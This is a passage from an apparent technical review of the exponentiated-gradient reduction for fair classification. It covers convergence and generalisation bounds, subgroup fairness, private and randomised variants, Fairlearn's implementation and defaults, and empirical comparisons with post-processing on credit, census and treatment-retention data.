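Running more rounds shrinks only the first term, since the second depends on the step size η and grows with it. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), each term is at most ν/2 after 4ρ²B² · log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds.

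### A million rounds, in theory

Demographic parity has two inequalities per group and ρ is at most 2, so the limit becomes 16B² · log(2|A| + 1)/ν² rounds, where |A| is the number of groups. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the limit is 1,600 × 1.609 / 0.0025, or about 1.03 million rounds, each with up to two training runs. Having ten groups would raise the limit only to 1.95 million, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, while halving ν would quadruple it.

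This is not a forecast, partly because ρ = 2 is generous. With a 60/40 split between the groups and a slack of 0.05, no classifier can make any entry exceed 0.65, and with ρ = 0.65 the same formula gives about 109,000 rounds. The theorem also prescribes very small steps. At ρ = 2 the learning rate is 0.000625, so no score can move by more than 0.00125 in a round.

Larger steps can work much faster, although the theorem's guarantee is then weak. In the ten-applicant example, the term ηρ²B is 1.69, so the bound never falls below that, yet the actual gap was 0.13 after three rounds. The bound must hold even if an opponent picks the worst possible violations in every round, while in a real run the violations come from classifiers trained on one fixed data set. The algorithm measures its gap in every round and stops as soon as the gap is small enough.

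Long runs also take up memory. *FIFA* (2022), which combines the reduction with a training loss for imbalanced data, points out that the algorithm must store every intermediate model to make predictions, which is less feasible for very large models.

### From the training data to new applicants

The algorithm finds an approximate saddle point on the training data, but the goal is the most accurate fair classifier for the population. Agarwal and colleagues identify three reasons the result can fall short: the algorithm uses sample averages in place of population averages, caps the multipliers at B, and stops at a gap of ν. More rounds can make the last two errors as small as the user likes, but only more data reduces the first.

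Let Q* be the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints in the population. For most common families of classifier, including linear rules with bounded weights and neural networks, the returned mixture satisfies, with high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + a sampling error of order 1/√n,

and it exceeds the limit in each inequality by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B + a sampling error of order 1/√n_j for each average in that inequality,

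where n_j is the number of training examples behind the average. The theorem assumes that the user sets the training slack in line with the sampling error, so that Q* also passes on the training data.

The term (1 + 2ν)/B comes from comparing the two players' options. Let v be the worst violation on the training data. The multiplier player could put all of B on it and would gain at most ν, so L(Q̂, λ̂) is at least err(Q̂) + Bv − ν. The model player could switch to any mixture Q that satisfies the constraints, which carries no positive penalty, so L(Q̂, λ̂) is at most err(Q) + ν. Together these give

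Bv ≤ err(Q) − err(Q̂) + 2ν ≤ 1 + 2ν.

With B = 10 and ν = 0.05, the guarantee allows 11 percentage points of violation on top of the slack, which is a lot after a million rounds. Reducing this to one point requires B = 110 and a limit of about 125 million rounds.

Most of those 11 points come from the last step, which assumes that fairness might reduce accuracy by as much as 100 points. In the two-classifier example from the background section, the most accurate classifier has an error of 10% and the best fair mixture has an error of 15.25%. Using that difference, 0.0525, in place of 1 cuts the extra violation to about 1.5 points. Users can also measure the violation on the training data instead of relying on the bound.

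Small groups get weaker guarantees because their averages rest on fewer people. Apart from a term for how flexible the classifier family is, the proof bounds the difference between a group's selection rate in the sample and in the population by

2/√n_j + √(ln 40 / (2n_j))

at 95% confidence. That is 3.4 points for a group of 10,000 and 34 points for a group of 100. The theorem also calls for a larger slack where n_j is small, so the algorithm itself enforces parity less strictly for small groups. Equalized odds makes this worse by splitting each group by outcome. If 40% of group b repay, then 400 people from group b in the data supply only 160 repayers, and the rate among those repayers is the one the constraint uses.

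Agarwal and colleagues let B grow like √n and ν shrink like 1/√n so that the optimisation errors stay comparable to the sampling error. The upper bound on the number of rounds then grows like n², so ten times as much data could require a hundred times as many rounds.

### Very many overlapping subgroups

A classifier can select applicants at equal rates across race and across sex but still reject every black woman. If black men, black women, white men and white women are equally common, a classifier that approves all the black men and white women and no one else selects 50% of each race and each sex. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and call for fairness across every subgroup that a given family of rules can define from the protected attributes.

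In principle, the 2018 loop could handle this with more inequalities. Eighteen yes/no attributes define 262,144 combinations, yet the limit on the number of rounds would be only about eight times the limit for two groups. But the work in each round grows with the number of inequalities, because the algorithm has to keep a score for each one and compute its violation. With continuous attributes, the number of distinct subgroups grows even faster.

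Kearns and colleagues avoid the list of scores by searching for the worst-treated subgroup in each round. If a subgroup gets different decisions from everyone else, membership in it helps to predict the decisions. The search is therefore equivalent to training a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone, which an ordinary learning algorithm can attempt. But this kind of learning problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple families such as linear rules. Because the two problems are equivalent, even checking a finished classifier for subgroup unfairness is hard in the worst case.

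The new multiplier player, called the Auditor, puts its whole penalty on the worst subgroup it finds. Because the Auditor can jump between subgroups, the model player has to change gradually for the averages to converge. In the version proven to converge in a polynomial number of rounds, the model player adds up the costs from all earlier rounds, perturbs them with random noise and trains on the result. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 105 million rounds, with many training runs in each.

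Their experiments use *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. It needs one training run per player per round, but is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. They tested it on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting high rates of violent crime and treating 18 attributes, mostly racial, as protected. Most error curves had flattened by 6,000 rounds. The trade-off ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness.

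Those unfairness figures weight the difference in false positive rates (for a lender, the share of defaulters approved) by the share of the data made up of the subgroup's actual negatives. A limit of 0.005 therefore permits a difference of 5 percentage points where that share is 10%, and 50 points where it is 1%. The weighting makes the statistics manageable but leaves the smallest subgroups with little protection.

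Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, then tested whether the simpler constraints were enough. They ran their own version of the 2018 reduction, with one constraint for each value of each protected attribute, and audited the results for subgroup unfairness. The reduction did much worse than the subgroup algorithm on three of four data sets and nearly as well on the fourth, which covered law students' bar exam results. On a small data set of students' grades, the subgroup algorithm removed all the unfairness it could detect with 2 points of extra error, while the simpler constraints left some even with more than 3 points.

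The same study shows the back-and-forth of the ten-applicant example on real data. With two protected attributes in the crime data, the first classifier had higher false positive rates for communities with many white residents and few black ones. The bias had reversed by round 7 and switched back by round 13. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the largest unfairness across 400 subgroups had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

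### When the base learner is not exact

Every guarantee so far depends on an exact base learner. Logistic regression is not exact, as the previous section noted, and neither are the gradient-boosted decision trees that Agarwal and colleagues also used. Boosting adds small trees one after another without revisiting earlier ones to find the best combination. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the best linear classifier. Kearns and colleagues write that their own guarantees rely on learners that "do not exist in practice".

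Both chains of inequalities in the proof rely on h_t being a best reply. If h_t falls short of the best reply by up to τ in each round, the bound on the gap rises to R + τ, much as in the multi-class theorem of Boubekraoui and colleagues. Running more rounds does not remove the τ.

An inexact learner also distorts the stopping test. The algorithm checks the model player's possible gain by calling the same base learner, which may miss a classifier that would reveal a large gap. The loop can then stop too early and wrongly report an equilibrium. The multiplier player's side of the test is unaffected, because it only requires finding the largest violation. A user can therefore verify that the mixture is fair on the training data, but not that it is the most accurate of all equally fair mixtures.

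Raising B may not help either. Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, assumes that an imperfect learner's shortfall is at most a fixed tolerance times the size of the weights it receives. Under this assumption, raising B shrinks the term (1 + 2ν)/B, but it also allows larger multipliers and therefore larger weights, which raises the limit on the learner's shortfall. Beyond some point, the fairness guarantee stops improving.

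In their 2018 experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a base learner that fitted a separate linear regression to the cost of each prediction and chose the prediction with the lower estimate. The subgroup algorithm converged within thousands of rounds on the bar exam data and behaved similarly on the crime data. On a sample of 2,021 people from the Adult census data, used to predict income, it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, and allowing more unfairness did not reliably reduce the error.

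Some models trained with the simpler constraints slightly outperform the subgroup algorithm on the task it was designed for. This couldn't happen if the learners were exact and training fully converged. Kearns and colleagues attribute it to the imperfect learners, but fictitious play can also converge slowly, and the experiments don't separate the two causes. They advise collecting the classifiers from all rounds and settings, discarding any that another beats on both error and fairness, and letting the user choose from the rest. This works whichever cause is responsible.

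### Keeping the protected attribute private

A regulator may hold data on race that a lender may not see. The two could train a fair model together on encrypted data, but the finished model might still reveal individuals' race. A support vector machine, for example, consists partly of records from its training data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires *differential privacy* for the protected attribute. Changing one person's recorded A may multiply the probability of any output by at most e^κ, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller κ means stronger privacy. (Most papers write ε for κ, but here ε is the slack.) The lender may still infer race from postcodes if the two are correlated in the population, but it learns almost nothing extra from any one person's record.

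The loop uses A in two places, and the private version protects both. It adds random noise to the violations before they enter the scores, and it replaces the base learner with a private one that picks good classifiers with high probability. The averages still approach an equilibrium, but less closely. The algorithm runs for a preset number of rounds instead of stopping when the gap is small.

Privacy changes what B costs. In the original loop a larger B only means more rounds. Here every round reveals a little about A, so more rounds require more noise in each. The achievable gap ν is roughly proportional to

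B / (q · √(mκ)),

where m is the number of records and q is the share of the data in the smallest combination of group and outcome. Raising B now loosens the guarantee on error while it tightens the one on fairness. If the smallest combination is a tenth of the size, the same ν takes about a hundred times as many records.

Jagielski and colleagues can remove most of this trade-off if the classifier may use A when it makes decisions, the family includes rules that decide by group membership alone, and the constraint covers only false positive rates. Setting B equal to the number of groups is then enough. However, the lender must openly use the protected attribute for each applicant.

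Jagielski and colleagues tested the private loop on the crime data, which has about 2,000 records, and found no good trade-off between accuracy and fairness at a meaningful level of privacy. A private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method did achieve one, although it needs A for every decision. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that with ten times as many records following the same pattern, the loop would have given its usual trade-off curve with meaningful privacy. Alabi later designed a different private algorithm for a broader class of problems, where the objective and the constraints are both convex functions of the groups' losses. It needs asymptotically fewer records than the method of Jagielski and colleagues, and exponentially fewer in some settings. Alabi also proves lower bounds on the error of any private algorithm for these problems at a given sample size.

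## Randomised classifiers, grid search and the software

The loop returns a randomised classifier, which in practice is a list of models with weights that sum to one. In the ten-applicant example, the best mixture combines two models. Model 1 approves only the five people who repay, and Model 2 approves those five and group b's three defaulters.

| | Weight | Selection rate, a | Selection rate, b | Overall rate | b's distance from overall | Error |
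|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5/9 | 67% | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 0% |
| Model 2 | 4/9 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 30% |
| Mixture | | 67% | 58% | 63% | 5 points | 13.3% |

Only the mixture stays within the 5-point slack. Its decision is random only for applicants on whom the two models disagree. Seven of the ten applicants get the same answer from both models, and each defaulter in group b has a 4/9 chance of approval.

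### When a lottery improves accuracy

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, construct a case where randomising helps even if the classifier is allowed to use the protected attribute. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not the Alekh Agarwal of the 2018 paper.) Half the population belongs to group a. Its members all have identical features, and three quarters of them have positive labels, which for a lender means they repay. Half of group b shares those features, and half of these people repay. The rest of group b has different features and never repays.

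A deterministic rule must approve all of group a or none of it. Exact demographic parity then requires the same choice for group b, so the rule must approve everyone or no one, and either choice misclassifies half the population. A randomised rule can approve a random half of group a and the half of group b that sometimes repays. Both selection rates are then 50%, and the error falls to 3/8.

The gain comes from the large block of people whom the classifier cannot distinguish. If repayment probabilities vary smoothly and the lender may use group membership (A), a separate cut-off for each group can reach any selection rate without randomising. The reduction often has neither advantage, because it can run without A at decision time and is limited to models the base learner can produce.

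### Identical applicants, different answers

A randomised classifier can give different decisions to two people with identical files, or to one person who applies twice. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, consider this both a violation of intuitive fairness and a security weakness. Even a classifier that is 99% accurate on each case will probably make a mistake if someone tries a few hundred times.

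Repeat applications can also violate the fairness constraint. Suppose everyone the lender refuses in the ten-applicant example applies once more. Group a's defaulters still have no chance of approval, because both models refuse them. Group b's defaulters now have a 69% chance of at least one approval. This raises group b's selection rate from 58% to 77%, which is 6 points above the new overall rate and outside the slack.

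One argument for randomisation is that a deterministic classifier always gives opposite answers to two nearly identical applicants on either side of its boundary. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that in certain cases no deterministic classifier can keep the difference in outcomes proportional to the difference between applicants. A classifier with a random cut-off can do so on average, provided that no single cut-off has positive probability. The reduction's mixture contains a finite number of models, so it gets only part of this benefit. Approval chances still jump at each model's boundary, but typically by that model's weight instead of from 0 to 1.

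### Fixing the draw, or removing it

The simplest remedy is to fix each person's draw, for example by computing it from a customer number. Someone who asks twice then gets the same answer, and group rates are still close to the mixture's in a large population. However, the lender has to recognise returning applicants, and two people with identical files can still get different decisions.

Fairlearn lets users pass an integer seed to make predictions reproducible, but the seed applies to a batch of predictions rather than to a person, so an applicant may get a different random draw if their row in the batch changes. If a lender scores applicants one at a time with the same seed, everyone gets the same draw, which amounts to choosing one deterministic rule at random.

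Another remedy computes the draw from the applicant's features. Let f(x) be the total weight of the models that approve an applicant with features x. In a procedure that Wu and colleagues attribute to Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, the lender sorts applicants by their features into many small buckets. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, gives each bucket a threshold between 0 and 1, and the lender approves applicants whose f(x) is at least their bucket's threshold. Applicants with identical features always get the same decision, and the selection rates are likely to stay close to the mixture's as long as no bucket holds a large share of applicants.

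The drawback is that people who are similar but not identical can get different decisions, because neighbouring buckets get unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues prove that this can be almost as bad as possible by constructing data sets of any size in which the procedure gives each pair of similar applicants different answers about half the time. The procedure also fails where the lottery was most useful. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example, half the population has identical features and must therefore share a bucket, so the rule again approves all of them or none.

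Using a single random threshold for everyone avoids the problem with neighbours, because it treats similar people as similarly as the original mixture did. Its expected selection rates are also correct. But the lender draws the threshold only once and then has to keep it. In the ten-applicant example, a threshold up to 4/9 reproduces Model 2 and a higher one reproduces Model 1, and both models break the constraint.

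Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that makes similar applicants likely to share a bucket. Suppose the mixture satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α · d(x, x′) + β

for every pair of applicants, where d measures how different they are. Their procedure raises α by at most 1/2 and β by a small amount, on average over the random choice of rule, and keeps the overall rates close to the mixture's with high probability. Someone has to choose d, though, and people may disagree about which differences between loan applicants should count.

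Finally, the lender can use just one model. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this is sometimes preferable, even if the model is less accurate or modestly violates the constraint. At an exact equilibrium, every model with positive weight is a best reply to the same multipliers, so the lender can get a candidate by running the base learner once at those multipliers. But equally good replies can differ greatly in fairness, as Models 1 and 2 do, and neither of these meets the constraint.

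### Grid search

Agarwal and colleagues offer a second algorithm, which trains one model for each multiplier value in a grid instead of solving the game. The user then picks the model with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness.

With two groups and demographic parity, the grid needs only one dimension. The multipliers affect training only through the charges δ_a and δ_b. These satisfy p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0, so choosing δ_a determines δ_b = −(p_a/p_b)·δ_a. In the ten-applicant example, δ_b = −1.5·δ_a, and the base learner can return five different classifiers.

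| δ_a | Approved in a | Approved in b | Error | Largest distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 30% | 60 points |
| −1 to −0.67 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 10% | 40 points |
| −0.67 to 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0% | 25 points |
| 0.67 to 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 30% | 20 points |
| Above 1 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 70% | 60 points |

None of these meets a slack of 5 points, and a finer grid would not help. A single classifier can meet it by approving the four repayers in group a and three people in group b, including that group's only repayer, for an error of 20%. But this classifier is a best reply only when δ_a is exactly 2/3, where it ties with several others. Larger data sets usually allow smaller steps between classifiers. In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but closely matched the exponentiated-gradient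 method on the test data.

The grid grows quickly with the number of groups. With k groups, it has k − 1 dimensions for demographic parity and twice as many for equalized odds, which constrains each outcome separately. At ten values per dimension, two groups require 10 training runs for demographic parity and 100 for equalized odds, while four groups require 1,000 and 1,000,000. Agarwal and colleagues had four groups when they combined sex and race in the Adult census data, and called both searches "prohibitively costly".

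Fairlearn's version, GridSearch, tries ten multiplier settings by default and allows more than two groups, though ten points cover three dimensions very thinly. It selects the model with the lowest weighted sum of error and constraint violation, with equal weights unless the user changes them. This rule doesn't enforce a limit on the violation. In the table above, the fully accurate classifier scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, while the one in the fourth row scores 0.25. If both are on the grid, the default rule selects the accurate one, which leaves group b 42 points behind group a.

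### Fairlearn's version of the loop

Fairlearn grew out of a project at Microsoft Research in New York. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* lists version 0.14.0, from June 2026, as the latest release. To use the exponentiated-gradient method, the user supplies a base learner and a constraint object, then trains on features, labels and a column of group memberships.

Fairlearn's current documentation lists the same defaults as its version 0.9 documentation. An older copy of *exponentiated_gradient.py* shows how the algorithm uses them.

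| Setting | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| eps | 0.01 | sets the cap on the multipliers, B = 1/eps = 100 |
| max_iter | 50 | maximum number of rounds |
| eta0 | 2.0 | sets the first learning rate, η = eta0/B = 0.02 |
| nu | automatic | tolerance ν, based on the sampling error in the first model's error rate |
| run_linprog_step | on | reweights the models found so far |

The name eps is misleading. Before version 0.5.0, eps set both B and the slack. It now sets only B, and the constraint object's difference_bound sets the slack. The documentation still begins its description of eps with "Allowed fairness constraint violation". A lender who sets eps to 0.05 to allow a 5-point violation instead lowers B to 20 and leaves the slack unchanged.

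Fairlearn also starts with a much larger step size than the published theorem prescribes, and shrinks it when the gap stops improving enough. As in the ten-applicant example, the first steps are too large for the theorem's bound to be useful (it cannot fall below about 0.85 at the initial step size, even with ρ = 0.65), so Fairlearn relies on the gap it measures.

The linear-programming step is the largest change. Algorithm 1 gives every round equal weight, so early models stay in the mixture even if later ones make them unnecessary. From the second round on, Fairlearn also solves for the best mixture of the models found so far. This is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, and it requires no new models. Fairlearn then keeps whichever mixture has the smaller gap.

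In the ten-applicant example, both useful models exist by round 3, so the linear program can find the weights 5/9 and 4/9 immediately. Plain averaging still gave weights of 3/4 and 1/4 after round 4. With B = 100 and ν = 0.05, the theorem's limit is about 103 million rounds, so a cap of 50 rounds makes sense only because the linear program and the larger learning rate can speed up the search so much.

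Reweighting can also shorten the list of models. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution that uses at most one more model than there are inequalities, which means at most five models for demographic parity with two groups. The older code keeps the unused models with zero weight, but a user short of memory could delete them.

Fairlearn returns the mixture from the round with the smallest gap, and it stops after 50 rounds whether or not that gap is below ν. Users should therefore check the gap, which Fairlearn records as `best_gap_`. If it is large, the returned mixture may not be close to the most accurate fair mixture.

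Two other Python toolkits offer the method. AIF360, originally from IBM, wraps Fairlearn's class. Holistic AI has its own implementation with the same values for eps, max_iter and eta0, and takes group membership as two yes/no columns. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, could not find a clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute AIF360's version or Fairlearn's reductions accept. Fairlearn's FAQ now confirms support for attributes with several values and for several attributes at once.

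### Running time and continuous scores

Fifty rounds with two training runs each make 100 runs, and checking the linear program's mixtures can add more. At ten minutes per run, 100 runs would take about 17 hours. The rounds have to run in order because each depends on the last, whereas a grid search can train all its models in parallel. For simple learners such as logistic regression, the surrounding calculations can take much of the time, and according to Fairlearn, doing them with matrix multiplication can make them substantially faster.

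The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance, and says that the guarantees require convex base learners. The 2018 theorems instead require a base learner that solves its training problem exactly, whether or not that problem is convex.

Fairlearn's predict function returns only 0 or 1 for classification, so it doesn't suit lenders who want a score. An internal function, _pmf_predict, returns the probability of approval, but this is the share of the weighted vote, not an estimate of the chance of repayment. In the ten-applicant example, this probability takes only the values 0, 4/9 and 1, so it cannot rank the five people whom both models approve. AIF360 and Holistic AI both have a public predict_proba method, and users should check whether it returns the same vote share before treating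 its output as a risk score.

If the base learner produces probabilities, a user could average them across the models using the mixture's weights. GridSearch can return its selected model's probabilities. But in both cases training constrained only the yes/no decisions, so two groups with equal approval rates at a cut-off of 50% may have very different rates at 70%. Defrance and colleagues note that methods designed for yes/no labels do worse on continuous scores than methods designed for scores. For continuous outcomes, Fairlearn's reductions support only a cap on each group's average error, which does not require the groups' predictions to be similar.

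## How the method performs in classification

Most experiments since 2018 have found that the reduction can remove much of a measured disparity with a modest loss of accuracy. Results are mixed on whether it does so better than post-processing, which is simpler and much faster.

### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four public data sets.

| Data set | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
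|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

The experiments used 75% of each data set for training and the other 25% for measuring error and disparity. The base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. Running the loop with slacks from 0.001 to 0.1 gave a curve of error against disparity.

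The baselines in the experiments were reweighting, relabelling, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. Reweighting weights the training examples once, before training, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Relabelling trains an ordinary classifier, flips the labels of training examples near its decision boundary until the disparity disappears, and trains again. Reweighting and relabelling aim only at demographic parity, so post-processing was the only baseline for equalized odds.

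The reduction generally matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and post-processing, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighting traded accuracy for fairness efficiently but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, though sometimes with more error than the reduction needed for a similar result. The relative loss of accuracy from enforcing fairness was largest on the Dutch census data.

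"Within statistical uncertainty" allows a wide margin on the smaller data sets. The COMPAS test set has about 1,980 people. If 400 of them share a race and an outcome, the rate measured for them is uncertain by up to 5 percentage points either way, half the largest slack in the experiments.

### The case for post-processing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that unequal comparisons have made post-processing look worse than it is. (Hardt co-invented the post-processing method.) Researchers usually require post-processing to remove all disparity, then compare it with methods that leave some disparity and can therefore have lower error. They also compare models whose underlying risk scores differ in quality, so a fairness method can appear superior only because its base learner predicts better.

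To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best decision rule for each group at any chosen slack. For the second, they used *unprocessing*, which keeps a fair model's scores but resets each group's threshold to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose a fair model is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap between the groups' error rates, while an ordinary model is 83% accurate with a 38-point gap. Neither model is better on both accuracy and fairness. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to only 82%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt would then expect the ordinary model, post-processed to a 5-point gap, to be at least 80% accurate.

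One study tested four learners (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), each alone and with up to five fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient and grid search. For each of the 20 resulting combinations, it trained 50 versions with randomly chosen settings, giving 1,000 models per data set. The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. Repeating those tasks with two groups and adding a medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models.

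For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and post-processed it to satisfy equalized odds within a range of tolerances. The post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into boosted trees, performed best among the methods that act before or during training. But exponentiated gradient took roughly 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, whereas solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

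On three of the five census tasks, however, the model that Cruz and Hardt chose to post-process had itself been produced using a fairness method, in one case grid search. They suggest that such methods may predict better partly because they use more computing power.

The size of the data probably matters too. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is close to optimal for equalized odds if the model's scores are close to the best possible estimates. Boosted trees trained on a million records may meet that condition, but models trained on the smaller 2018 data sets may not, which could explain why post-processing sometimes had higher errors in 2018. Cruz and Hardt raise the same possibility for their medical survey, which has about 49,000 records and gave their most variable results.

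Some of the study's tests were also easy. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had, before any correction, a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks and below 1 point on two. The study covers only equalized odds and tabular data, so it doesn't show which method is better for demographic parity.

### Deciding without the protected attribute

A common reply is that post-processing requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made. Cruz and Hardt's version does require this, because it applies a different rule to each group. This is a serious obstacle in US consumer lending. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, note that the law lists nine characteristics, including race and religion, that must not influence lending decisions. They also point out that replacing an approved scoring model with one trained under fairness constraints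 may require new regulatory approval, while post-processing uses the existing model's scores.

The published comparisons provide little evidence about a lender that cannot use the protected attribute at decision time. In the 2018 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues included the attribute among the features so that every method could use it when making decisions. Cruz and Hardt's comparison gives post-processing the same access. Neither study measures how much accuracy the reduction keeps without that access.

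The reply also applies only to post-processing that uses recorded group membership for each decision. Another form of post-processing needs A only during setup. As an earlier section showed, the best decision rule without A needs only the fairness charges, the applicant's chance of repayment and their probability of belonging to each group. A lender could keep its existing repayment model, train a second model to estimate group membership, and combine the two. With two groups and demographic parity, the charges reduce to a single number, which the lender can adjust until approval rates match on held-out data.

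Its success depends on how accurate both sets of probabilities are. The reduction does not need accurate probabilities because its base learner only has to return good yes/no decisions.

### More than two classes

The multi-class extension of the reduction has done well against simpler alternatives. Boubekraoui and colleagues tested it on seven multi-class and three yes/no data sets, each with 1,000 to about 31,000 records. They compared it with plain logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost (a boosted-tree program), a resampling method called DEMV, a post-processing method called Blackbox, and the original exponentiated-gradient method.

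On the multi-class data, at least one version of the extension dominated plain logistic regression, its base learner, in 90.5% of comparisons on fairness and F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The largest improvement in a fairness measure was 92%. Predictions became somewhat worse on the two data sets with the most classes.

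The gains were less clear on the yes/no data sets, where two of the three versions are the same as the 2018 method. Plain logistic regression was never dominated, because it predicted better than the fair models. Enforcing demographic parity on the Adult data also widened the gaps in error rates between men and women. This can happen whenever the groups' outcome rates differ, because the algorithm enforces only the constraint it is given.

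Blackbox gave a worse overall trade-off than applying no correction, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. But Boubekraoui and colleagues did not match the methods' slacks or unprocess the models, and their data sets are far smaller. Results also depended on the base learner, as DEMV did best with random forests and the reduction with XGBoost.

### Training on private synthetic data

An organisation that cannot share its records may release artificial records generated under differential privacy instead. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on artificial records and tested them on real ones. They compared eight fairness methods on four data sets, using three learners, 12 levels of privacy and 20 repetitions.

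Exponentiated gradient reduced disparities moderately but consistently, and kept accuracy close to that of uncorrected models trained on the same synthetic data. Grid search was unreliable, and its results were mostly hard to distinguish from those of the uncorrected models.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared two post-processing methods with two reductions, scoring each method by giving equal weight to its predictive performance and its disparity. The better post-processing method beat the better reduction in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, but the average difference was small, at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

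Part of post-processing's advantage could have come from the data, because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned it on real records they had held back, while the reduction enforced its constraint on synthetic ones. Post-processing still came out ahead when they tuned it on private data instead, and adjusting the reductions' settings did not change the ranking. They attribute this to post-processing working directly on predictions, which are less distorted than the noisy records the reduction has to learn from.

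### Predicting who will leave opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the reductions in disparity can be and who is worse off as a result. The study used records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States. One task was to predict which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them extra support. A false positive is a patient the model wrongly flags as likely to drop out. Before any correction, the false-positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

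| Black–White gap in false-positive rates (points) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighing before training | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | not run |
| Separate thresholds (post-processing) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Exponentiated gradient removed most of the gap but did no better overall than reweighing, which needs only one training run. Post-processing left the smallest gaps except with neural networks, where Wang and colleagues suspect that scores bunched near 0 and 1 left little room to move the thresholds. They did not combine exponentiated gradient with neural networks because they considered weighted training of them unstable, but Cruz and Hardt had run that combination.

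The second task was to predict who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Exponentiated gradient cut the racial gap from 13–15 points to between 0.4 and 1.2, while reweighing left a gap of 5.7 points with random forests and 5.0 with boosted trees.

With all three methods, the gap often closed because the false-positive rate rose for one group, and sometimes for both. In a clinic with few staff, that means spending more time on patients who do not need help. The predictions were also weak to begin with. Given a randomly chosen patient who dropped out and one who did not, even the best model ranked the one who dropped out higher only 69% of the time.

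Removing race and the other sensitive attributes from the inputs barely changed overall performance, but the gaps remained. This suggests that the reduction might lose little here if it did not use race at decision time, though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

### Accuracy is not profit

Most of these studies count mistakes or summarise how well a model predicts, but lenders care about money. One default can wipe out the interest from several good loans. Suppose that, in the ten-applicant example from earlier sections, each repayer earns the lender 100 and each defaulter costs it 500.

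| Decision rule | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, no constraint | 5 | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Most accurate within the 5-point slack | 5 | 1.33 on average | 13.3% | −167 |
| Most profitable within the 5-point slack | 3 | 0 | 20% | 300 |

The fair mixture with the fewest errors loses money because it equalises approval rates by accepting defaulters from group b. The most profitable fair rule instead rejects two repayers from group a. The reduction can find this rule if the lender puts its gains and losses into the costs, as the 2018 framework allows. A lender who keeps the standard error count may wrongly conclude that fairness is unaffordable.

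The evidence from real credit data is more encouraging but indirect. Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight fairness methods, including Celis and colleagues' constrained algorithm but not exponentiated gradient, on seven credit data sets of 1,000 to 307,511 applications. The protected attribute was the applicant's age group. They found that methods acting during training balanced profit and fairness well, and that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

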